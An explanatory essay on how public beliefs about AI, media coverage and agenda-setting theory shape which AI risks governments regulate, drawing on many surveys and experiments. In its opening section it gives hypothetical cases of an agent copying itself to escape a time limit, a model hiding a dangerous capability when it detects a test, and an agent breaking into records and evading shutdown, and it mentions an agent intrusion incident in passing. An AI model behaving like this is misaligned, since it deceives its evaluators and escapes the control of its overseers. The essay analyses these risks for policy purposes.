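# How public beliefs about AI shape which risks governments act on, and how this compares with what developers worry about

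## The two sets of risks, and how governments choose what to act on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think needed a human mind. It writes text, makes pictures, holds conversations and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments have started to pass laws about AI, mostly to deal with harms that are easy to picture, such as faked videos of real people, chatbots that endanger children, and the copying of creative work. The companies that build the most capable systems also warn of less familiar risks, such as that they might lose control of their own systems or that a system might mislead the people who test it.

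One explanation for this gap is that the public's picture of AI indirectly determines what the law covers. People have a working idea of what AI is and how it behaves, which psychologists call a mental model. Someone who thinks of AI as a clever tool will look out for people misusing it or for jobs it might replace, but may never consider that it could work against its owner. On this account, voters complain about the risks they have noticed, and lawmakers regulate what voters complain about.

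This explanation is appealing, but others are possible. Lawmakers may act on faked videos because those videos have already hurt people, regardless of what anyone believes AI is. They may also prefer to act on whatever is easy to ban. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be clear about what the risks are and how a worry becomes a law.

### The risks themselves

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording, made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened. For example, a schoolboy might use a phone app to put a classmate's face on a naked body. The copyright dispute is mostly about companies training AI on huge collections of books, pictures and songs, often without asking or paying the people who made them. A novelist may then find that a chatbot can write passable imitations of her work. The worry about jobs is that employers will use AI instead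 of people, as when a firm dismisses its translators and keeps only one to check the AI's output. Concerns about children's safety are mostly about chatbots. For example, a lonely fourteen-year-old might talk every night to a chatbot that acts as his friend, and it might go along with him when he brings up suicide.

Developers, meaning the companies that train frontier models, together with their staff, have the less familiar worries. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

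Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop or reverse. Suppose a company sets an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer on its own) to speed up a slow database. The agent's time limit gets in the way of the task, so it copies itself to a rented server and keeps working there after the engineers end the job. Nobody told the agent to do this, and the company doesn't know where the copy is.

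Deception of evaluators means a model misleading the people who test it, for example by hiding an ability or behaving better when its inputs look like a test. Suppose testers check before a release whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. The model can answer correctly but gives wrong answers because the questions resemble a test, and a month later it gives a customer the right ones. The damage is indirect, because once a model can do this, a reassuring test result is much weaker evidence about every other risk.

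Loss of control is easy to confuse with misuse, in which people use AI as a tool to do harm. In a case of misuse, a criminal might tell an agent to steal a hospital's patient records. In a case of loss of control, a clerk might ask an agent to reconcile some bills, and the agent might break into the records system because that is the quickest way to finish, then get around the staff who try to shut it out. The harm to patients is the same, but the remedies differ. Police can arrest the criminal, and a developer can screen its customers or train its model to refuse such requests. Those measures don't help in the clerk's case, because the clerk asked for nothing wrong. The developer has to prevent that break-in through how it trains, tests and contains the model.

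Some of the familiar harms, such as deepfakes, are misuse, which developers also worry about a good deal. Others, such as copying and job losses, are neither misuse nor loss of control, because the systems do what their owners want. The chatbot that goes along with talk of suicide is harder to classify. Its developer presumably never wanted that, so the problem has the same cause as loss of control, in that training did not produce the behaviour the company intended. But it is not loss of control, because the company can switch the chatbot off.

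### From belief to law

The claim that public beliefs about AI shape government action involves five stages. *Belief* is people's mental model of AI. *Concern* is how worried people say they are about a risk when a pollster names it. *Salience* is how high they rank an issue among the other issues they want government to deal with. The *policy agenda* is the short list of problems officials are seriously working on at a given time. *Law* is the last stage, and a risk can drop out at any step before it.

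Readers of polls most often confuse concern with salience. A woman may sincerely tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI escaping human control, but talk about rent and hospital waiting times when asked an open question about what the government should be doing. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) used an open question like this, borrowed from an earlier British election study. It asked people to name "the two or three main things" government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians say. A politician deciding how to spend a year in office has more reason to care about those answers than about how worried people say they are.

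*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives more general reasons to keep the stages apart. This review of surveys from North America and Europe warns that what people think about a thing differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Answers also shift with the wording and order of the questions. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the public opinion questions in it ask what people think. So there is most evidence about beliefs, and less about anything that would put pressure on lawmakers.

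*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides good evidence that people's beliefs about AI are linked to what they want from government. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who chose between invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly four times the gap on either of the other features, although in China the preference was too weak to be statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Being on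 the political left or right made no difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals but only measured the beliefs, so something else about worried people could explain why they prefer safer proposals. These choices also don't show how salient AI is to people, since someone can pick the safer of two proposals without ever raising AI unprompted.

Government policy matches public preferences poorly. Lundgren and Tallberg compare their results with the broad approach of each major power. The European Union's approach comes closest to what respondents preferred. The United States, where policy has favoured innovation and left much to the market, is furthest away, even when compared with the preferences of Americans. Because the comparison uses general approaches rather than particular statutes, it could miss a good deal of law on narrower harms. Still, the mismatch suggests that public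 preference alone does not determine policy. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else did, which may help explain the mismatch, since many lawmakers come from these groups.

Getting onto the agenda does not guarantee a law either. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as a success only when officials choose one idea over its competitors and formally enact it. Political scientists have studied for half a century why some problems get through these steps and others stall. Their theories long predate worries about frontier models, which is an advantage here because nobody shaped the predictions to fit AI.

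### News coverage and the stories people tell about causes

In the autumn of 1968, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet chosen a presidential candidate, what they saw as the key issues. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine sources that supplied most of the town's campaign news (five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks). The correlation between what the news emphasized and what voters emphasized was 0.967 for the most prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw quote Bernard Cohen's earlier remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

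McCombs and Shaw also tested whether voters were paying attention only to news about their own side. They took voters who leaned towards a candidate and compared their priorities with all the news, then with the news about their own party. All the news was the better match in 18 of 24 comparisons. It also seems unlikely that editors were simply following these readers, because five of the nine sources were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. But the study covers one town, a handful of broad issues and a few weeks, and it compares voters as a group with the media as a group. Events could also have influenced both. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations fitted the idea that the press sets the agenda but did not prove it.

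If the idea is right, a risk with identifiable victims has a large advantage. Each new victim is a new story, often with a court case, and the repeated coverage makes people give the issue higher priority. A finding from a laboratory test may get a story on the day the report comes out, then nothing until the next report. It is also more likely to be a minor story. McCombs and Shaw found that news organisations agreed less on minor stories, where editors have more room to choose, than on major ones, so whether people hear of a test result may depend on which outlet they follow. The theory therefore predicts high concern but low salience for loss of control, meaning that people worry about it when a pollster brings it up but otherwise forget about it. It also predicts that this could change quickly if the coverage did.

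Public concern about a risk depends on how reporters describe it as well as how often they cover it. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) trace how research in this field moved from studying which issues are prominent to studying which of their attributes are, which brings it close to the study of framing. Framing means describing an issue so that some causes, victims and remedies stand out more than others. For example, a reporter could describe the incident with the agent that broke into the hospital records while reconciling bills as a cyberattack or as operators losing control of a machine. If most reporters choose the cyberattack, even heavy coverage of loss-of-control incidents will leave the public more worried about hackers.

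In a 1989 article on what she called causal stories, the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people treat a bad condition as government's business only once they trace it to human action. For example, people may see a dry reservoir as bad luck until someone shows that the water company drained it. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* describes her four kinds of cause. Accidental causes are matters of fate, like floods. Intentional causes involve people who knowingly did harm, and the chapter's examples include companies that chose profit over controlling their pollution. Inadvertent causes involve people who acted on purpose but did not intend the result. Mechanical causes involve harm done through a machine, or through people following a routine, that someone else set in motion.

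A deepfake easily fits an intentional story because somebody chose to make it. So does copying, where a company made the choice. Cases about children and chatbots start out as stories of inadvertent harm, and much of the argument is over whether the company knew. Loss of control is harder to tell as an intentional story because a machine comes between people's actions and the harm, and no one wanted the outcome. People who oppose regulation can describe it as the kind of accident that happens with new technology, or deny that it happens outside a laboratory. On Stone's account, it will be hard to get loss of control treated as a public problem until someone tells it as a story of blame. Developers may have unintentionally made that easier, because a company that warns in writing about a danger and then goes ahead anyway gives its critics material for an intentional story.

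### Windows, shocks and long quiet periods

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of what legislation requires besides public attention. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way, which suits AI well. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials decide that a condition needs action because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists draft and argue over solutions, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Occasionally a policy window opens, which is a period when someone can join the three streams.

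Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most policy windows close before anyone uses them, as attention shifts to other problems. Because the windows are short, solutions may have to exist before a problem gets attention.

For a risk with identifiable victims, the streams meet fairly easily. The harm to victims is the problem, and the solution is often a new clause in an old law, since legislatures have long dealt with forgery, harassment and the protection of minors. A risk that shows up mainly in laboratory tests has a weak problem stream, but its policy stream could be stronger if experts drafted rules on testing and reporting while the issue drew little political attention. So Kingdon's theory predicts long inaction on loss of control and then, if a window opens, a law that closely resembles what experts had already drafted. The theory is less helpful in explaining who joins the streams.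 Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) point out that it leaves unclear who the agents are and how they deal with one another. This gap matters for AI because the same developers may be reporting the problem, proposing the solution and lobbying over the outcome.

Disasters can open windows by acting as focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem up the policy agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, wrote that scholars often mentioned such events but seldom studied them systematically, and he did a systematic study of natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried to expand or contain the issue afterward. An event's effect depended partly on its nature and partly on who made up the policy community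 around it. The later encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and adds that not every event works as one.

A laboratory result does not have these features in the way a flood does. Even an alarming result shows only what could happen, in a setting built to test for it. In Birkland's work, it also matters which groups are ready to respond when an event occurs. Bereaved parents and illustrators can organise as victims and speak from experience. People who might be harmed by a future loss of control do not know who they are, so the groups pressing the issue will consist mostly of experts and campaigners, opposed by companies with strong reasons to limit attention to it. On this account, tests alone will not move the agenda, but a real incident might if someone is ready to explain what it means. AI had no clear case of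 this kind until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for a much-cited book, set out a study of eight American issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. Policy on these issues barely changed for long periods, then changed a great deal in short bursts. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. Twenty years later they thought it dangerous and somewhat dishonest, and an industry that had seemed secure lost its protection. Baumgartner and Jones argue that every issue has competing images but the public tends to attend to one at a time, and that when the dominant image changes, policy often changes too.

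Their later essay *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* explains the two speeds. Most of the time politics works by negative feedback, like a thermostat. Pressure from one side brings out pressure from the other, and policy stays about where it was. In a burst, the feedback is positive, so each change makes the next more likely. Leaders sense that the public is worried and talk about the issue, which worries the public more and leads them to talk more. Bursts can also begin in one place and spread, as when Mississippi's attorney general found new legal arguments against the tobacco companies and others copied them.

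This theory divides the familiar harms in a way the others do not. Baumgartner and Jones set apart issues such as child abuse, where the activity has "no politically legitimate defenders" and opponents of action have no rival image to offer. Sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm children look like issues of this kind. Copyright and jobs also have plenty of identifiable victims, but the large companies that oppose action can offer a respectable image of progress and economic growth. The theory predicts quick laws on deepfakes and children's safety and a long stalemate on copyright and jobs. Loss of control should also see stalemate for as long as the dominant image of AI is a useful tool. If that image turned negative, policy could change fast and go further than anyone had planned, as it did with nuclear power.

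### Issues that start inside government

The theories so far mostly assume that pressure comes from outside government. *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (Cobb, Ross and Ross, 1976) distinguishes the public agenda from the formal agenda of decision makers and describes three ways for an issue to reach officials. Under *outside initiative*, a group with little access to power has to win over the public before officials will listen. Under *mobilization*, political leaders put an issue on the formal agenda themselves and then try to interest the public in it, usually because they need people's cooperation. Under *inside initiative*, people in or close to government raise an issue and settle it among themselves, without trying to involve the public.

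Families and artists will mostly have to take the outside route, and for them the claim that public beliefs about AI shape government action has a fair chance of being true. A risk known mainly from laboratory tests is a natural candidate for inside initiative, because few people understand the tests, many of them already advise governments, and the remedies are too technical to interest most others. If loss of control became the subject of legislation this way, voters' beliefs about AI would have had little to do with it. Mobilization poses a different problem for the claim, because officials act first and the public becomes concerned afterwards. The feedback that Baumgartner and Jones describe runs in both directions at once, so evidence that public worry and new laws rose together doesn't show which came first. Finding out requires knowing the order of events in particular cases and who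 was involved when officials wrote the bill.

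## What people think AI is, and which risks follow from it

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They weighted the sample to match the national population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. The survey found that 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. The other 28% said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. These figures come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog essay that reanalyses the survey's public dataset and counts only the answer about guessing words as correct.

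Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains how a chatbot actually produces an answer. The language model behind it takes in some text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. To build the model, a company first trains it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, then trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of the model's answers. Both rounds adjust the same huge set of numbers, called the model's weights. Nobody writes the answers the chatbot gives, so there is no entry to correct when one is wrong.

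The database answer is partly right, though. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which found the same assumption among women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, notes that a chatbot with a search tool does retrieve information. The survey also made people choose from a list, so some of the 45% may have had no idea how a chatbot works and picked the option that sounded most familiar.

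Using chatbots does not seem to correct mistaken beliefs about how they work. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as everyone else. Only 51% of all respondents knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes things up. A third thought chatbots followed writing rules set by programmers, although college graduates and frequent users did better on that question.

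Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked a more open question. In February 2026, 5,119 American adults named the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8% and images and videos at 7%. Only 3% named search engines. Fewer than one person in 200 named AI agents, the kind of system that appears in most accounts of loss of control. Most people's experience gives them little reason to think of agents. Of the adults who used chatbots, 86% used them to search for information, so many would understandably see a chatbot as a better search engine. Pew ran the survey five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers may be different now.

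### The comparisons people choose

Multiple-choice questions can only capture ideas about AI that the pollster thought of. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After they removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, 11,790 metaphors remained. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

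Tools, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, made up 10% of the answers, as did brains. Search engines made up 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each. Search engines and libraries together made up 14%, far below the 45% who chose the database in Searchlight's survey. The two questions differ, but the gap suggests that people hold the database view less firmly than the 45% implies. Many seem to accept that description when given it but don't think of it on their own.

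An AI that turns on its owner hardly appears among the 20 metaphors. A few people mentioned the Terminator films, and one compared AI to a tame wolf. About 2% described a plant or some other living thing that grows, possibly beyond human control. But when Cheng and colleagues scored the metaphors for warmth, by measuring how close their wording was to words like "friendly", every common metaphor except the thief had a warm average. Only 57 people (0.5%) described AI as a thief that takes people's writing, art and jobs. So the one plainly hostile metaphor was about copying and job losses, two of the harms that already had identifiable victims.

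Over the sixteen months, the share of metaphors that treated AI as a person rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine. The share who compared it to a tool showed no clear trend. These changes came before AI agents were widely used.

People who compared AI to a thief trusted it much less, and people who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, sex, ethnicity and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. Cheng and colleagues say that these correlations, which come from a single questionnaire, cannot show that a metaphor causes anyone's attitude. Someone who already distrusts AI will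 presumably choose an unflattering comparison. The results do suggest that how people picture AI matters to their attitudes, though these factors together leave most of the variation in trust unexplained.

### Where the correct answer falls short

Teaching everyone the right answer to Searchlight's question would not necessarily make them worry about loss of control. The first of the six misconceptions on Lin's list is "It just predicts the next word", which people take as a description of the whole system when it is true of only one part. The words a model predicts can be a command to open a folder or send a payment. If the company has given the model the right tools, software carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model is still only predicting text, but it now controls a series of actions. Tools also change what it can do. On one test of genetics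 questions, a model that could query scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A person who has learned only that chatbots predict words has no more reason to expect an agent to escape its limits than a person who pictures a database.

The other five misconceptions are that models can only produce the average of what is on the internet, that they just memorise their training data, that they remember either everything or nothing about a user, that safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing at all. The one about the filter probably matters most for regulation. If a model's good behaviour came from a separate part, a government could require that part and inspect it, as it does with the guard on a circular saw. But safety training changes the same weights that hold the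 model's knowledge and skills. Companies also use external filters, and Lin points out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training or a filter is responsible for a model's behaviour when the company keeps the weights private. People therefore have to rely largely on testing to learn how such a model behaves, so a model that misled its testers would be a serious problem, though someone who believes in the removable filter has no reason to see why.

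Lin argues that both extremes lead to poor governance, because people who see a model as a parrot underestimate the risks from its unreliability and from its use at scale or for harm, while people who see it as a sort of person turn to premature questions about its rights. Some of these mistakes have reached written rules. The publisher SAGE warns authors that a model might reproduce large chunks of existing text, which fits the picture of a lookup table, and gives less attention to the more common problem of paraphrase without credit. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* filed citations that AI had invented, some courts issued orders about "AI use" in general instead of about made-up sources. Lin does not show that the mistaken picture caused the rule in either case, and the publisher or the judges may have just wanted to write a rule quickly.

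### One system described in four ways

How people picture AI could make some risks easier to imagine than others. For example, a company that manages rental flats might use one AI system to answer tenants' messages, keep repair records and pay contractors.

Suppose a tenant thinks of the system as a database. She can easily imagine it billing her for rent she has already paid because a record is out of date, or leaking her address. She might also ask whether the company had permission to store everything in it. Loss of control will seem strange to her, because a database does nothing until someone asks it a question. Deception of evaluators will seem strange too, because a database returns the same entry to an inspector as to anyone else, so she would expect a system that passed its tests to be safe afterwards.

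Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will ask who is using it and what for. They will think of misuse, such as a landlord using it to write threatening letters, and job losses, such as a company using it to replace its clerks. The idea that an AI system might resist being switched off will sound silly to them, because ordinary tools don't resist being put away.

Seeing AI as a companion raises different worries, such as a lonely neighbour talking to it every night and no longer seeing his friends. One respondent in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2026 survey, wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." Someone who trusts a system in this way can be betrayed by it, so she can easily imagine it deceiving people. But she will imagine a user who gets hurt or loses money, and is unlikely to think of an engineer who receives a misleading test report.

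Developers' concerns are easy to imagine only when people picture AI as an agent. An employee told to close repair requests faster might mark broken boilers as fixed. He might borrow a colleague's password if his manager takes his away, or behave perfectly on the day the auditor visits. Most people have met or heard of someone like this, so they can easily imagine an AI system doing the same. But picturing AI as an agent also makes the copyright dispute harder to see, because people rarely ask whether an employee paid for every book he learned from.

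Among Searchlight's respondents, 21% chose the prewritten script. If programmers wrote every answer, they also chose to write the harmful ones. This makes the harm look intentional, and therefore like government's business. It also makes loss of control seem like a bug that the company could fix by deleting a line of code.

All of this is inference from how databases, tools, friends and employees normally behave, and people can hold several pictures of AI at once and switch between them. But the inference leads to predictions that experiments can test. If people come to see an AI system as acting on its own, they should worry more about AI. If the rest of the chain from belief to law works, they should also want tighter rules.

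### What happens when researchers change the picture

Changing how people picture a problem may change what they want from government. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to prefer rehabilitation to punishment than those who read about it as a beast preying on the city. Whether the same happens with AI is less clear. *AI metaphor studies: an overview* (2025) describes an argument by Olivia Guest and others that some human-like metaphors distort how people see these machines, "humanising them while dehumanising us". Such critics assume that the wording changes what readers believe.

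Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested that assumption with 815 Americans. They took published articles about AI and made two versions of each, one with human-like wording and one without. For example, one version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as how far they agreed that humans may one day be unable to turn off advanced AI. Across articles on language models and on recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including views about loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

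A change of wording may be too slight to change how people picture AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried something stronger, five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A comparison group watched nothing. The 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The companion video raised the ratings and the other two did not. A second study nine months later, with 604 people, found the same. So a short video can change what people think AI is, at least immediately afterwards. Chen and colleagues also measured trust and reliance, but they did not ask about laws.

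The best test of the whole prediction comes from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments (their plans were published in advance) with 2,702 American adults in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In three of the experiments, some people read that Corion acts independently. It turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. Others read that Corion cannot turn itself on or do anything by itself. Everyone then rated how harmful AI in general may be and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI.

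In the first experiment, which had 254 participants, the description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from about 12 to 75 out of 100. Perceived harm from AI rose too, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations), which researchers usually call a small effect. The effect was even smaller in the two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people. Reading about an autonomous Corion accounted for about 1% of the variation in perceived harm in one and 0.3% in the other. Support for bans did not change significantly in any of the three experiments.

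In all four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. This could be because some people are wary of new technology in general and so give worried answers to both questions. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that frightening people about AI would increase support for bans.

Still, the experiments rule out only a large effect on policy views from reading one description. They are compatible with a tiny effect, so they do not prove that a change in concern leaves policy views unchanged. Suppose the correlation of 0.51 in the first experiment were entirely due to fear of harm causing support for bans. Then a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm should have raised support by about 0.14. Support actually rose by 0.12, which a sample of that size cannot distinguish from zero. In the largest experiment, the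 same reasoning predicts a rise of only about 0.06, still too small to detect reliably.

The measures were also a poor match for the risks that developers describe. The questions about bans included one on AI-enhanced humans and one on the development of sentience, meaning the ability to feel. Someone who found Corion's independence unsettling might have wanted a law on testing or emergency shutdown, but no question covered either. Corion also did nothing harmful with its freedom. It skipped work to read about the weather, which is far less serious than breaking into a company's records. Results for sentience were inconsistent. Describing Corion as able to feel raised support for bans by 0.30 standard deviations in one experiment, lowered it slightly in the next and had no effect in the last.

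These results only partly support the claim that public beliefs shape government action. Seeing an AI system as autonomous makes people see AI as somewhat more dangerous. But a very large change in how people pictured AI produced only a small change in concern and no measurable demand for bans. If mental models influence the law, they probably do so through years of repeated exposure, or by affecting which harms people notice, more than by making people want AI banned.

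### Does knowing more make people want regulation?

In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who knew more about AI agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, as did people who saw it as high-risk. Support also rose with age, education and income, but did not vary with political ideology or with trust in government or technology firms. Average support was strong in every country, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa.

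This does not show that better education about AI would produce more pressure for laws. The survey did not change what anyone knew, and people who follow the news about AI may be both better informed and more worried to begin with. People can also want regulation without wanting it to put safety first, and the survey's most privileged respondents cared less about putting safety first than others did.

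*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that support tends to rise when people learn about a particular danger, such as the misuse of AI to watch them, discrimination by automated decisions, or the loss of some of their power to decide things for themselves. People seem to know little about the rules themselves, even a law as prominent as the European Union's AI Act. They can therefore support regulation without knowing how a model works or what the law already requires, which helps explain how strong support can exist alongside the confusion in Searchlight's survey.

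Hou and colleagues found something similar when they gave a separate group of 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading them, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. People also lost confidence in safety testing, though this result is less certain because the questions before and after were different. The result was inconclusive for beliefs about loss of control, which matter most here, and 97 people are too few to rule out a modest change.

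Technical knowledge can also calm people. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Users with a background in computer science, or a lot of practice, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to produce it, and came away with a general fear of AI. The experienced users are right about ordinary glitches, but the same habit could lead them to dismiss an early sign of loss of control as another bug.

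## What the public fears and how high it ranks AI

Few Americans mention an AI system escaping its owners when pollsters ask what AI is, but most say the danger worries them when pollsters raise it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

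That question doesn't specify how AI would threaten human survival. Developers could lose control of an AI system, or a terrorist could use a chatbot to design a virus. In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Together, the two results imply that at least a quarter of respondents were concerned about human survival but more worried about misuse than about agents.

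People who worry most about misuse of AI may also fear loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that covered both. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use models to harm others. This ranking fits the common view of AI as a tool.

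The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In that article, a truck driver from rural Minnesota brought up the robots in *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

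"Human control" can mean leaving ordinary decisions to people as well as preventing an AI system from escaping. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier operation. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out of it altogether. A woman who thinks a judge should decide parole would naturally tell a pollster that human control is very important, even if she had never thought about a model that resists being switched off. The eight-in-ten figure therefore probably overstates how many people share the developers' worry, and the CBS question comes closer to measuring it.

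Pew's best-known question is even vaguer. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. When Pew first asked in 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Much of this concern may be about privacy. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

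When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, they seldom mention loss of control. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and the damage misinformation and deepfakes do to the truth. Only a few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to be in control of it. These interviews took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more people might mention control now.

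### AI against everything else

All of these questions mention AI. To find out how salient AI is, a pollster has to avoid mentioning it. The polling company Gallup does this by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, as Gallup (2026) notes in its results for May, so people answer in their own words and Gallup then sorts the answers into categories.

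The table that accompanies Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% or less in every month from April to October 2026. In October, 26% named the government as the country's biggest problem and 17% named inflation. Almost nobody named technology, even in the weeks after three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

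*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. This is compatible with the result of Gallup's poll, conducted earlier that month, because the two polls asked different questions. Voters in the Fox News poll could call AI regulation very urgent and still think the same of hospitals, housing and the border. Gallup's respondents had to think of AI unprompted and put it above everything else.

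A low score on Gallup's question doesn't prove that people are indifferent, though. Corporate corruption drew less than 0.5% in October, yet Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine* describes a poll in which 64% of respondents believed that things in America are "rigged for the elite". People can strongly resent corporate power and still name inflation when allowed only one answer. Sorting the answers into categories could also hide some worry about AI, since "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment.

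AI ranks low even on more forgiving measures. In April 2026, the pollsters in Gizmodo's article asked people to rate the importance of 39 issues, and AI came 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue. Such a rise can matter to a politician planning for the next election, even from a low starting point.

### One poll, two headlines

How worried voters appear about AI depends on what a poll asks them. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

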